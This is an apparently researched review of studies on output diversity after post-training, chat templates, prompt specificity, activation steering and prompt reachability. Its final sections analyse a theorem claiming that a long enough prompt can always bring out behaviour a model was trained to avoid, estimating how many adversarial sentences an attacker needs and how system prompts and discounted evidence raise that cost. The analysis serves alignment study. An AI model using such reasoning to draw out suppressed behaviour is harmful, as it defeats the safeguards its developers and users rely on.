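Yang and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens per step, for base and post-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. They used five tasks: multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, text that must avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings. The type of detail differed by task. They added demonstrations to the multiple-choice prompts, 15 words at a time to the news prompts, 25 words of plot at a time to the story prompts,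 and more banned words to the word-avoidance prompts.

For long replies, they estimated entropy from the surprise of the tokens the model actually drew. Let Z_t be the surprise of token t minus the entropy at that step. Entropy is the average surprise, so Z_t averages zero whatever text came before, and the values at different steps are uncorrelated. If the variance of each is at most C, the variance of their average over N tokens is at most C/N. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

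P(|average of Z_t| ≥ ε) ≤ C / (Nε²)

The error therefore shrinks as replies get longer, and it was small after about 20 tokens. Longer replies don't reduce a second error, which occurs because a small sample misses rare replies. The estimates rose for this reason as the researchers increased the number of sampled replies from 4 to 64. The reported values are therefore lower bounds, and ratios between two versions of the same model are more reliable than the values themselves.

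Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. In the extreme case, at the start of the reply, the base model's branching factor was 12 and the post-trained model's was 1.2. Over five tokens, those values correspond to about 250,000 effective openings for the base model and 2.5 for the post-trained model.

Instruction tuning and preference training both contributed to the reduction, but which contributed more differed between two sizes of OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor for stories by 42.3% and preference training lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.

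The gap also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model and 1.28 for the assistant. The two- to fivefold reduction comes from tests at a temperature of 1.

Added detail had a smaller and less consistent effect. More text lowered the branching factor for news articles, but more banned words raised it, and there was no clear pattern across all the models and tasks. To rank the causes, Yang and colleagues calculated how much the average branching factor changed between the settings of each variable, then divided that by the total for all variables. Post-training accounted for around 80% or more on every task, far more than detail, model size or model generation.

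That ranking probably understates the effect of detail. The formula averages over models before comparing the levels of detail, so an increase in one model can cancel a decrease in another. The shares also depend on how far the researchers varied each factor. Going from 15 to 30 words of a news article is a small change compared with turning a base model into an assistant.

### Why the effect of detail fades

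Prompt detail affected the branching factor most near the start of the reply. It changed the initial value and how quickly that value fell, but replies to prompts with different amounts of detail ended up with roughly the same branching factor. The exception was prompts with almost no information, which led to replies that ended much earlier.

The branching factor fell even when the prompt was a random string, so the fall doesn't require a meaningful topic. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base models and assistants, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. A reply therefore seems to narrow partly because the model conditions on what it has already written, which fits the low entropy that assistants show on their own text. As the reply gets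 longer, the details in the prompt become a smaller part of the context.

### Lists of things to avoid

Yang and colleagues suggest that banned words widen the output because negation is hard to process. They also see this as part of a broader pattern in which unexpected text raises the branching factor. In one test, a model had a plan for a warehouse robot to carry a fragile package down a corridor. The branching factor tended to be higher after a message that a cart was blocking the corridor, or after random characters, than after a message that all was going well. The effect was weaker in heavily post-trained models.

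The Japan example suggests a simpler explanation, that a ban can remove the model's most likely answer and leave many less likely ones. If so, banning words the model would almost never have used should have little effect, whereas if negation itself is the cause, such a ban should widen the output about as much as a relevant one. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their robot test doesn't distinguish the two explanations because a blocked corridor is unexpected and also rules out the model's most likely next step.

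Telling a model what to include can narrow its output more than telling it what to avoid. "No museums" rules out some plans but leaves open what replaces the museums. "Spend the mornings in parks" also rules out museums in the morning, and it specifies what to do instead.

### A few words in an assistant's style

Yang and colleagues think post-training narrows output so much mostly because it steers the model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would already have been fairly predictable. On this view, post-training can narrow output without rebuilding the model's probabilities from scratch.

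In one test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model wrote most of each reply, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on a set of general requests and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. Superior ability in the smaller model is unlikely to explain the result, because it had far fewer parameters.

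The few words in an assistant's style worked like a prefill. On the latent-concept view, they are good evidence that the rest of the document is an assistant's reply, so the base model could narrow its output without any change to its weights.

However, the design favors this hypothesis because the assistant intervened exactly where the base model was least certain. Choosing the words at those points might narrow the output regardless of their style. A useful control would insert a human writer's words at the same points. If they narrowed the output as much, the assistant's style would not explain the effect.

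### Chat templates

Software usually wraps each message to an assistant in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn. The template lengthens the prompt without specifying what a good answer contains, but it can still narrow the output a great deal.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five small post-trained models on nine tasks, including story completion and suggestions for books and travel. Each model received the same instructions both in its full template and as plain text. For most tasks, the researchers measured how much the replies to one prompt differed in meaning. For the others, they counted the topics, places or titles that came up in 1,024 replies and calculated the entropy. Plain text gave more diverse replies in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short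 stories, the diversity score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for a random piece of news, one model wrote mostly about science with its template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

The researchers then removed the template in stages. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones in the same layout improved diversity only slightly. Plain-text labels for the user and assistant gave more diversity than the full template, but much less than the bare instruction. So the model seems to respond to the conversational layout as well as to the exact markers it saw in training. Entropy was also lower early in the reply when the template was present.

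This fits the persona account, since a template is strong evidence that the Assistant is about to speak. It also fits the view that post-training taught the model to act in the Assistant's turn, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Some of the extra variety may be of little use. Without a template, a post-trained model may continue the instruction as if it were part of another document, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a bare request for a poem about cats. Both an original answer and a failure to answer can raise a diversity score. Yun and colleagues also trained models with different formats and found that keeping the same format in training and use was crucial for math problems and for following precise instructions, but made little difference on tests of knowledge. Removing the template to get more varied stories may therefore reduce accuracy on other tasks.

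### Narrower steps, longer replies

A low branching factor doesn't always mean that a model has fewer replies available, because post-training also changes their length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the total entropy of a reply, including the uncertainty about where it will end:

H(N, Y | x) = H(N | x) + H(Y | N, x)

N is the length of the reply and Y is its text. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about length, and the second is the uncertainty about the text once the length is known.

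One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on math, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task. The instruction-tuned version had a lower branching factor in all 12 comparisons, but the difference varied widely. It was 6% lower for Qwen3-8B on math (1.16, down from 1.23) and 82% lower for Gemma-3-12B on sentence completion.

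Total entropy fell sharply on most tasks, but not always for stories. Gemma's branching factor for stories dropped from 8.68 to 2.16, while its total entropy rose by 29%, from 692 to 892 nats. Dividing these totals by the average entropy per token implies that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, which more than offset the smaller number of choices at each token. Qwen's total for stories barely changed, and Llama's fell by 64%.

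A higher total doesn't guarantee more varied plots, because many of the extra branches could be rewordings of the same story. So Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the replies to a prompt differed in meaning. At the same length and average entropy per token, the tuned models' replies differed less than the base models' did. But entropy per token predicted differences in meaning about three times as strongly in the tuned models (a coefficient of 2.01, compared with 0.69). Less of the variety that remains in tuned models seems to come from changes of wording alone.

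### Do models all give the same answer?

Low variety matters more if different models also converge on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do, and called this an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

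Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The researchers also labelled answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models. Of those, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

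The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare. Among the new answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it overstates how uniform the answers are in general.

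Their second objection is that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treated values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with answers to different prompts, whose median similarity was only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate expected from different ideas. Real convergence remains, but the contrast is much smaller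 than the original comparison implied.

Neither study shows whether the models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and people given the same prompt might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase diversity had little effect, and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the prompt instead. They compared "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five other versions chosen in advance. One asked for a creative metaphor, one for a memorable metaphor without clichés, and one for a metaphor inspired by an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for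 startling imagery. The last told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

One measure of diversity was effective rank, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Like the branching factor, it is the exponential of an entropy, so it is low when a few directions dominate. The poet prompt raised the average effective rank within a single model from 17.4 to 28.9, and the effective rank across all 15 models together from 43.7 to 120.2. Every reworded prompt produced more diverse answers than the original in at least 79.6% of the combinations of topic, measure and level of comparison. The prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers, so longer answers don't explain the increase.

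These prompts are more specific than the original, because "avoids clichés" rules out metaphors that the original allowed. They still made the output more varied, probably because they steered the models away from a dominant answer. With the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the common choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

There is much less evidence that the prompts produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify doubled, from 20% to around 40%. Some of these may contain new ideas, and others may just be obscure. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were better. Rewording the prompt clearly makes the language more varied and the most common idea less frequent, but a user who needs ten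 different ideas can't assume that asking for originality will produce them.

### Detail and accuracy

For questions with a right answer, variety matters less than whether the most likely reply is correct. *DETAIL Matters* tests most directly whether detail helps. It used 30 reasoning tasks that GPT-4 wrote in detail and then rewrote in moderate and vague versions. GPT-4 answered 60% of the vague versions correctly, 70% of the moderate ones and 83% of the detailed ones. The smaller o3-mini scored 34%, 51% and 68%. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of task.

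| Task | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Code understanding | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decisions | 52% | 55% | 54% |

Each kind had only six tasks, so one task changes a score by about 17 percentage points. The large gains in math and logic are hard to explain as noise, but the small differences in the last two rows could easily be noise.

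A bigger problem is how the study made prompts vague. It told GPT-4 to keep the core question but remove guidance and constraints, and it scored every version against the same answer. In a math problem, a constraint is often a number needed to solve it. If "How long does a 300 km trip take at 60 km/h?" becomes "How long does a long trip take?", a model can no longer work out that the answer is five hours. Nobody checked the tasks by hand, and a GPT-3.5 model graded the answers. Part of the gain may therefore show only that a problem is easier to solve when the prompt contains all of it.

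Another result suggests that a prompt can improve accuracy without adding detail about the task. Adding an instruction to think step by step, which gives no information about the problem and rules out no answers, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the vague versions from 60% to 72%, a slightly larger gain than moderate detail produced.

### Can wording be too specific?

Schreiter's master's thesis, *Prompt Engineering* (2024), measures the specificity of individual words using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, so that "poodle" is below "dog". Schreiter replaced a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable nouns or verbs in exam questions with alternatives of low, intermediate or high specificity. He then calculated the correlation between the words' average specificity and the accuracy of four models on three sets of questions.

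More specific verbs went with lower accuracy on grade-school math in three of the four models, with correlations of −0.78, −0.87 and −0.89. These correlations are strong, but each is based on only ten data points. Five of the study's 24 correlations were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. After a strict correction for running 24 tests, only the two strongest math correlations remain significant.

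Even those losses may not be due to specificity. Replacing the nouns with vaguer words also hurt performance, and the largest loss for Mistral Large 2 came from replacing all of them with words of low specificity. Any unusual substitute can make a question awkward or change its meaning, and the model used to identify each word's intended sense was right only 79% of the time. The results therefore support the advice not to swap plain words for rarer ones, but they provide little evidence about adding useful facts.

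Schreiter also proposes an ideal range of specificity, based on where the number of correct answers was highest. But if most questions have average specificity, most correct answers will too, even if accuracy is the same at every level. The range would need to be based on the proportion of correct answers instead.

### Different measures of specificity

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that give the same name to different changes.

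| Source | What makes a prompt more specific | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | More demonstrations, source text or banned words | Combines different kinds of detail |
| *DETAIL Matters* | Less predictable wording (higher perplexity) | Odd phrasing scores as detail |
| Schreiter | Words lower in WordNet's tree | Ignores how words combine into constraints |
| Bhuiya and colleagues | Every reply that fits it also fits the other prompt | Many pairs of prompts can't be ranked |
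| *What Prompts Don't Say* | More stated requirements | Counts strict and loose requirements equally |

Adding "no flights" to a request for a seven-day trip to China makes the prompt only two words longer but excludes many routes, so the prompt becomes more specific by the containment test that Bhuiya and colleagues use. Adding a long, polite thank-you makes the prompt longer without excluding anything, and could lower its perplexity because the phrasing is so common. Replacing "trip" with "pilgrimage" keeps the length the same and scores higher in WordNet, but it changes what the user is asking for.

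In *DETAIL Matters*, several of these properties changed together. The detailed prompts averaged 124 tokens with a perplexity of 45.7, while the vague ones averaged 57 tokens with a perplexity of 18.9. The gain in accuracy could come from the length, the wording, the guidance or the facts that the vague prompts lacked. To separate these causes, a study would have to vary one at a time, for instance by comparing the effect of adding a necessary fact with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

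### Too few requirements and too many

The number of stated requirements is probably the most practical measure of detail, because users can control it directly. Leaving out a requirement can make the output worse, but so can listing many. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, stating up to 19 requirements reduced how often models met each one by as much as 19%.

Small losses on each requirement add up when a reply has to meet all of them. If a model meets each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of 3 requirements 94% of the time but all of 19 only 68% of the time. If the longer list also lowers the rate for each requirement by 19%, to about 79%, the chance of meeting all 19 is about 1%. Failures probably cluster in certain replies, which would make the chance of meeting every requirement higher than this, but a long list is still much harder to satisfy in full.

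This affects which details are worth adding. If the loss builds up evenly, each extra requirement lowers the rate at which the model meets each of the others by about one percentage point. Adding an eleventh would then lower the rates for the first ten by about 10 points in total. That is worthwhile if stating the new requirement raises its own rate from 40% to 90%, but not if the model would have met it 98% of the time anyway, as models did for many of the unstated requirements in that study. A user can check by running the shorter prompt several times and adding only the requirements that the replies miss.

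## How far a prompt can move a model

Most prompts ask for modest changes, such as a friendlier tone, a particular role or a fixed layout, and current models usually make them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, measured how much difference an instruction makes. They had GPT-4.1-mini score replies from 0 to 4 for how clearly each expressed a target. When the target was an exact word or phrase, such as "hooray" to show enthusiasm, replies from Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.00 without an instruction and 2.57 with one.

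It is harder to say how prompting compares with changing a network's activations directly, or whether there are outputs that no prompt can produce.

### Prompting compared with activation steering

One might expect activation steering to have more effect than a sentence of instructions, because developers can increase its strength as much as they like.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods at three levels of precision: a general aim (such as expressing autonomy), a manner (such as describing decisions as one's own) and exact wording (such as using the term "self-authored"). They covered personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets per level in each area. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas. Each score is the harmonic mean of how well the replies express the target, follow the user's instruction and read as fluent text, so a very low score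 on one pulls down the overall score.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Steering, direction from a difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering, trained direction | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched prompting on general aims. The difference-of-averages method produced stronger expression of those aims than the plain prompt (3.02 against 2.66 for expression alone), but its answers followed instructions less well or were less fluent, which cancelled the advantage. For exact wording, the method did hardly better than no steering. On the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with examples were ahead at every level. The comparison did not disadvantage steering, since the researchers had 70 pairs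 of answers per target for building each direction and tuned its strength on separate questions, while the plain prompt used neither the pairs nor the tuning.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with two Gemma models in *AxBench*. Prompting beat every steering method they tried, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with sparse autoencoders did especially badly, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the test underestimated it. When they used supervision to select and label the features, it performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Prompting probably still works better, though by a smaller margin, since it had also beaten fine-tuning in *AxBench*.

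Steering looked better when Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used it to control summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism, and 0.79 with strong steering. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally powerful.

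These results are compatible with the others because Braun and colleagues scored strength and quality separately. A measure of sentiment alone would rank a cheerful summary with false claims above an accurate one that is slightly less cheerful. As the researchers increased the steering, models began to invent facts that suited the target, and then to repeat the same words. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering still makes the newer Qwen3.6-27B less coherent at high strengths.

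Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining prompting with steering. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 at a third of the steering strength it otherwise needed. We would expect this if the two effects add in log odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found in their experiments.

### Where in a reply a prompt acts

Prompts may do less damage because they act unevenly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under a steering instruction and computed the activations at each token with and without that instruction. Write x for the original prompt, x′ for the prompt with the instruction, y for the reply and A_i for the activations at token i. The effect of the instruction at that token is

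Δ_i = A_i(x′, y) − A_i(x, y)

Instructing Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, produced a large Δ at some tokens and a Δ close to zero at others. Standard activation steering adds the same vector at every token, including those where a prompt would change almost nothing.

This could also explain why steering failed to produce exact wording. Making the word "hooray" appear once in a reply takes a large push at one point. A constant push strong enough to do that is likely to be too strong everywhere else.

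Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength vary with the activations themselves:

steered A_i = A_i + m · max(0, w·A_i + b) · z

Here z is the direction and m the overall strength, and the method learns z, w and b from prompted replies. It outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. The researchers could leave out training replies in which the prompt had failed, so the method may imitate successful prompting rather than average prompting. Still, prompting's lead seems to come partly from how people have built steering methods so far, rather than from a limit on what changing activations can do.

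### Which next tokens a prompt can produce

These comparisons used ordinary instructions, so they don't show what the best possible prompt could do. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied that question with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with how inputs steer a system. Suppose the text x₀ is fixed and someone can put a prompt u of up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set is

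R_k(x₀) = {y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model output y after u and x₀}

In the experiments, y was a single token and the temperature was zero. At that temperature a model always outputs its most likely token, so y was reachable if some prompt made it the most likely one.

The researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. With up to ten prompt tokens, the token that really came next was reachable more than 97% of the time in all three models (Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B). This is the easy case, because the real next token fits the passage and was probably often the model's first choice already. The 75 tokens that the model ranked highest were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the targets were picked evenly from across the whole ranking, the figure for Falcon-7B fell to 46%.

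All of these are lower bounds, since a search can miss prompts that would have worked. Among the evenly picked targets that the search reached, a token's original rank had little effect on the prompt length required. A prompt of four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

That is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian picture, in which a lower prior takes more evidence to overcome. But the search could use any string of tokens, including strings unlike anything in the training text, and the argument that training makes a model Bayesian gives little reason to expect Bayesian behavior on such input. Either way, a developer can't assume that no prompt will produce an output just because it is very improbable under ordinary prompts.

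### From one token to a long answer

A reachable token isn't necessarily probable. A token can rank first with a probability of only 5% if every other token has a lower one. At a temperature of 1, the model would produce it about once in 20 attempts.

For a long answer, the same few prompt tokens have to steer every token of the output. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so there are about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens. At temperature zero, each prompt leads to exactly one reply, so these prompts can reach at most about one in 2¹⁴⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible 100-token strings. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so the count doesn't put any particular useful answer out of reach, but it does rule out reaching anything like 97% of long outputs in general.

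Sensible answers may be much easier to reach than this suggests, because each token helps determine the next. When an assistant supplied a few early words, a base model's branching factor often fell quickly. A prompt may therefore need to do little more than produce the right opening, if the model would then continue as desired.

The limit on prompt length also matters because, without it, a user could paste in the whole answer and ask the model to repeat it. Most texts would then be reachable, but the user would learn nothing new. A more useful test would be whether a short prompt can produce an answer that the prompt doesn't already contain. We can't tell from the single-token results whether this is possible.

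### Distributions that are hard to produce

Making one token the most likely is also easier than setting the probabilities of all of them. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target distributions over the whole vocabulary and searched for prompts that brought the model's output distribution as close as possible to each, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used GPT-2 and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried both ordinary tokens and "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the network in place of tokens and can't be typed by a user.

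Soft prompts generally came closer, but even they failed on some targets. The models matched distributions with very low or very high entropy fairly well, and those in between were the hardest. Among the hard cases, targets were easier to match when a few tokens had much more probability than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model were also easier to match than random ones, even when they came from a different model.

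Part of the reason is the last step of the network, which computes the scores for the whole vocabulary from one much shorter list of numbers, h:

scores = W h

If h has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in at most 2,000 independent ways. For most sets of 100,000 scores, therefore, no prompt can produce an exact match. A nearly uniform distribution needs only scores that are almost equal, and a concentrated one needs only a few high scores, but a random distribution of medium entropy has no simple structure like these. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with random weights, so training doesn't cause it.

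A suitable prompt may exist even when a plain request doesn't work. A 70–30 split between two answers has very low entropy, so by these results it should be fairly easy to approximate. But when researchers asked a post-trained model for such a split, it always gave the same answer.

Attention imposes another limit. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, using a softmax to set the weights. Putting a prompt in front of a passage changes the head's output at a given token to

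(1 − λ) × (output from the passage alone) + λ × (output from the prompt alone)

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. The prompt can draw attention away from the passage, but it can't change how the head divides the remainder. If one word in the passage had twice the weight of another, it still does. In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued on this basis that prompts can bring out skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it tasks that require new patterns of attention.

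Bhargava and colleagues used a similar split to prove that a prompt of k tokens cannot make an attention layer produce certain outputs. An output is unreachable when the passage's own contribution points too far away from it for the prompt to cancel the difference. The amount the prompt can cancel is at most proportional to k.

Both limits hold strictly only within one layer. By the next layer, the prompt has changed the passage's activations, so the relative weights can change too. The limits are therefore consistent with the experiments in which models learned new meanings for labels from demonstrations.

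### The Behavior Expectation Bounds theorem

Developers often care more about whether a prompt can bring back behaviour they trained a model to avoid than about unusual distributions. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds to prove that such a prompt always exists, under assumptions that are stronger than they may appear.

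It starts with a score for every sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. The framework then treats the model's distribution over whole texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the prior of the ill-behaved part, and it can be tiny but not zero. The theorem also assumes that P₋ remains ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score of at most γ, a negative number. Finally, it assumes that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning that each additional sentence in text drawn from P₋ supplies, on average, more than β nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊, however long the text already is.

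Given these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved part are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If s is a text of n sentences drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the second ratio averages more than βn. At least one such text must do as well as the average, and that text serves as the prompt. As the odds rise, the model's next sentence becomes more and more like one from P₋. Wolf and colleagues show that the average score then differs from that of P₋ by at most

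2 × [(1 − α) / α] × [P₊(s) / P₋(s)]

With n sentences, this gap is less than ε. Xie and colleagues made a similar argument about demonstrations, but here the concept the prompt selects is bad behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in a million and each sentence adds 0.5 nats of evidence for it. The log odds start at −13.8, the natural logarithm of one in a million, so reaching even odds takes 28 sentences (13.8 / 0.5 = 27.6, rounded up). Bringing the average score within 0.1 of γ takes about 35 sentences by the formula.

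If further training cuts the weight tenfold, to one in ten million, an attacker needs only 2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6 more sentences, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. Each further tenfold cut adds the same number, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in ordinary use adds about 14 sentences.

Choosing the best of several replies helps in the same limited way. If a developer generates 100 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows by log(100) / 0.5, or about nine sentences.

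Good behaviour earlier in the context helps more, because it counts as evidence for P₊. Under additional assumptions, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of a well-behaved system prompt. With values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one model, a ten-sentence system prompt would add about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length. The model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect, so an attempt spread over a conversation takes more text in total than a single long prompt.

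Training might also make the evidence stronger. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger for a post-trained model than for a base model on the two behaviours they compared. In the example, if training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds would fall from about 69 to 28. The behaviour would be rarer in ordinary use but take a shorter prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues present the idea that training strengthens the evidence as a conjecture, and two behaviours are too few to establish it as a general effect.

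### Is the model really a mixture?

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that training text comes from many sources, some worse behaved than others. An ideal base model would reproduce that mixture. But Arora and colleagues found in small networks that post-training can change the probabilities within each part as well as its weight in the mixture, so the result may no longer be a mixture that contains the original ill-behaved part.

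The assumption also contains much of the conclusion. If P is a mixture, it gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ does, so for a text s of any length,

log [P₋(s) / P(s)] ≤ log 1/α

With α at one in a million, the model's total surprise at a text from P₋ can exceed P₋'s own by at most 13.8 nats, however long the text is. The model must therefore soon predict ill-behaved text almost as well as P₋ does. If it remained 0.1 nats more surprised per sentence, the gap would reach 100 nats after a thousand sentences, which no mixture with that α allows. The same per-sentence gap would exceed the limit for any fixed α once the text was long enough.

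The paper's summary of the theorem, that a prompt can trigger any behaviour with some finite probability, is therefore too broad. A model could have a one-in-a-million chance of writing an insult at every sentence, whatever came before. The insult would always have a positive probability, as every output does under softmax, but no prompt would make it more likely. This model can't be a mixture of the required kind, because a part that keeps writing insults would soon exceed the limit above.

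The requirement that P₋ stay ill-behaved after every prompt is also strong. Much bad behaviour in real text is temporary or depends on the situation. A character who insults one person may be polite to the next, and a story about a liar may end with a confession. If P₋ covers texts like these, some prompts will make even the ill-behaved part behave well. The proof needs bad behaviour only after the prompt it uses, so a weaker assumption might be enough, but someone would have to check that it holds for that prompt.

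Scoring sentences one at a time makes the result easier to satisfy, because a model that writes one hostile sentence and then apologises would count as misbehaving. Wolf and colleagues say one could score paragraphs instead, but this would change α and β.

### What the experiments measured

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 13B chat to show the opposite of a behaviour such as agreeableness, and treated text from the copy as text from P₋. They then gave the original model longer and longer samples of this text.

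The original model's predictions moved towards those of the copy, and its average behaviour fell along an S-shaped curve. A line fitted to the first few sentences predicted that the change would come at about three sentences, close to where it occurred. An aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These results support the central mechanism, that ill-behaved text in the prompt makes more such text likely.

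The numerical estimates are less certain. The researchers estimate that β was between 5 and 20 nats per sentence and log 1/α between 18 and 30. The second range puts the weight of the ill-behaved part between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. At 20 nats, a single sentence would multiply the odds by almost 500 million. Much of that evidence probably has little to do with behaviour. The copy was trained on a narrow set of short statements, so its text is also distinctive in style and subject, and these differences count towards β.

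The experiments covered opinions and personality traits, which a model can express without special knowledge. The theorem is about whether a model will do something. Even a prompt that stops the model from ever refusing can't give it an ability it lacks.

### If a model discounts suspicious evidence

The assumption that β never falls to zero mainly affects how long the prompt must be. Wolf and colleagues show that they can relax it by letting the evidence per sentence shrink as the text gets longer, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of sentences. The total evidence then still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works, but the required length can change enormously.

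| Evidence from sentence n, in nats | Sentences to even odds, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 28 |
| 0.5 / √n | About 210 |
| 0.5 / n | More than 500 billion |
| 0.5, then 10% less each time | Never |

In the last row, the evidence totals at most 5 nats. That multiplies the odds by about 148, so the odds of the ill-behaved part never exceed roughly 1 to 6,700. If the evidence shrinks with the square root, a tenfold cut in the weight adds about 70 sentences instead of fewer than five, so training that makes the behaviour rarer would also protect more.

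A model might discount evidence like this because it has learned why such prompts occur. The theorem treats the prompt as text that either P₋ or P₊ might have written, but in a chat the user wrote it, and some users paste in hostile text to provoke a well-behaved assistant. After ten hostile sentences, P₊ could predict an eleventh as well as P₋ does and still predict a polite refusal as the reply. Further hostile sentences would then provide no evidence about the assistant, and the total in the example would stop at 5 nats, as in the last row of the table.

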